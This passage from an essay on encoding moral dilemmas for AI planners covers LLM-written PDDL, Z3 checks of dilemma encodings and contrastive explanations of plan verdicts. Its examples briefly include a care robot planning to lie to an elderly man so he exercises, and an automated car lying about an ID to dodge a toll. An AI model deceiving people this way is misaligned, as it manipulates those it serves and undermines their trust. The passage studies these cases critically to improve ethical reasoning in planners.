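Other researchers have asked language models to write the planning model itself. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) distinguishes between PDDL that a program can parse, PDDL that a planner can solve, and PDDL that is equivalent to the intended problem. When asked to write planning problems, the best model tested produced an equivalent one only about 32% of the time.

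*PDDLCoder* (August 2026) lets a language model revise its PDDL repeatedly until it works or the attempts run out. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the method yielded executable plans for 89.6% of the problems. GLM 4.7 Flash wrote syntactically valid PDDL in only 37.7% of cases and Llama 4 Scout in only 6.6%, often because they repeated the same failed correction.

The 89.6% and the 32% measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the models improved at capturing what a person meant. A plan can run correctly even if the encoding misrepresents the situation. If a language model encoded the switch case but left out the trolley's advance, the PDDL would still be valid. The five would be alive at the start and nothing in the encoding could kill anyone, so the planner would achieve the goal by returning an empty plan.

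For an ordinary puzzle, comparison with a reference model would expose errors in the encoding. Moral stories often have no single reference model. Two accurate encodings of the footbridge case, for example, can lead to opposite verdicts. A language model that reproduced one published encoding exactly would also reproduce its author's modeling choices.

### Testing whether a dilemma is a dilemma

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a language model write both the facts and the duties. Their study, from October, used Gemma-4 31B to extract 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. For each one, the model wrote a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂, as statements that are either true or false. A logic solver called Z3 then checked three conditions:

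- P and D₁ can be true together;
- P and D₂ can be true together;
- P, D₁ and D₂ can't all be true together.

An encoding that passes describes a conflict in which the agent can fulfil either duty but not both. Of the 185 encodings, 156 passed.

The value of such a test is clear from the example in the researchers' own instructions to the language model, about a man who steals bread for a starving child:

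```
premise  the child is starving
         the man has no legal means to get food
         bread is stolen
duty A   if the child is starving, bread is stolen
duty B   bread is not stolen
```

This encoding fails the second condition. The premise already states that the bread is stolen, so the man can't fulfil the duty not to steal. Deleting the third line of the premise fixes the encoding. The solver found the same kind of error in eight of 130 dilemmas that a language model had invented. In another 20, the agent could fulfil both duties, and one more dilemma contained a syntax error.

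But an encoding can pass the test without describing a real moral dilemma. When values conflict, the instructions recommend writing one duty as a statement and the other as its negation. Any such pair passes if the premise neither implies the statement nor rules it out, including "the car is red" and "the car is not red". The solver also checks only the encoding, so if a neighbour in the novel would gladly have given the man some bread and the language model left her out, the encoding would still pass.

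De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that the solver doesn't check the story and that their encoding can't express one duty outweighing another. They suggest weighting the duties, which would bring back the problems of turning rules into penalties that can be traded off.

They used the 156 dilemmas to train a smaller model, Gemma-4 4B, and didn't use the encodings to reach verdicts. The model wrote competing arguments about each dilemma and was rewarded according to its own judgments of which were better. The table compares the model before and after this training.

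| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model gave more consistent verdicts, but its moral judgment didn't improve. These results are about the smaller model's answers, not the quality of the encodings. Similarly, though, Z3 can show that an encoding's statements are consistent, but not that they fit the story.

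### Asking for the reason behind a verdict

A person can find some errors in an encoding by asking which fact or action a verdict depends on. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) uses an example based on the film *Robot & Frank*. A care robot's goal is to get Frank, an elderly man, to exercise. The robot can beg him or lie that its owners will scrap it if he doesn't stay healthy. The designer has marked lying as bad in itself and begging as neutral.

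If the planner chooses the lie, a moderator can ask why the robot doesn't beg instead. The program adds begging to the model as a requirement, forbids lying and plans again. It then reports that the first plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that the second is permissible because begging him is not bad. A moderator who disagrees can see which entry to question.

The longer 2022 paper by Krarup and colleagues explains how the program finds these reasons. The program writes the principle as a logical formula and looks for the smallest sets of facts that determine the result. Suppose a plan contains a lie and a theft, both bad in themselves. Either one is a sufficient reason for the deontological principle to forbid the plan. But removing only the lie wouldn't make the plan permissible, so the program lists both as actions the user must avoid.

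Sometimes no permissible plan contains the user's alternative. For example, a railway worker might ask why a do-no-harm program didn't pull the lever. The program first searches for a permissible plan that includes pulling it. When it finds none, it drops the moral requirement, plans again and reports that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the one man's death.

Such explanations can expose errors that the verdict hides. The 2022 paper contains a misprint that defines a fact as bad if its value is greater than zero, which is also the definition of good. If a program used the misprinted definition in that paper's version of the switch case, do-no-harm would still forbid pulling the lever and permit refraining, as it should. But the reason for forbidding the pull would be that it causes the five to survive. Anyone reading that explanation would notice the mistake at once.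 (The explanations printed in the paper name the man's death, so the program itself presumably has the correct sign.)

The user study in the 2022 paper tested whether explanations help people predict a robot's next verdict, not whether they help people find errors in an encoding. Some explanations also covered the option of refraining, but this made no statistically significant difference to the predictions. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may already compare an action with refraining on their own.

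An explanation can refer only to what is in the model. If the designer left out the trolley's brake, a user will discover this only if they think to ask why the bystander didn't use it.

### Other encodings and other readers

Designers can look for hidden choices by encoding the same story in more than one way. They can split a variable, add an option or extend the run, and see whether the verdict changes. They can also vary the numbers. In the hospital case, the car lies as long as the penalty for lying is below 5, so a designer who chose 2 but would have accepted 6 shouldn't rely on the result. For models of this size, each new check takes almost no time.

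A program can give the expected verdict even if its encoding contains an error, such as putting the train on two tracks at once. Designers can find such errors by reading the run step by step. They can also test the encoding by changing the story in ways that should change the verdict, as Berreby and colleagues did when they swapped the numbers of people on the two tracks.

Language models could make such comparisons easier by writing many encodings of one story. If the encodings led to different verdicts, that would point to an encoding choice that needs to be justified. Matching verdicts would be weaker evidence that the encodings are sound, because all of them might leave out the same person.

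People affected by the decision may notice what the encoding leaves out. In the hospital case, ID B might belong to somebody who could receive the toll bill or a visit from the police, but the model records only that the car lied. The owner of the ID would probably raise this sooner than the designer or the passengers. In the insulin case, Carla could say how much insulin she keeps in reserve, which would help estimate her risk of dying.

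Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, propose involving society when designers choose the moral attributes for automated driving. Their method draws on collective values and refines the attributes over repeated rounds to build an explicit ethical goal function for the vehicle. This gives people other than the programmers a say in what the goal function should rate as good or bad. A review of a whole encoding would also have to cover the facts, the available actions and the point where the run ends.

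Few of those people will read PDDL, so they would need the assumptions in plain language, along with verdicts and reasons for some concrete cases. They may still disagree, and then somebody has to decide whose numbers go into the model. For example, if the passengers set the penalty for a lie at 2 and the owner of ID B sets it at 20, the car lies under the first penalty and takes the side road under the second.
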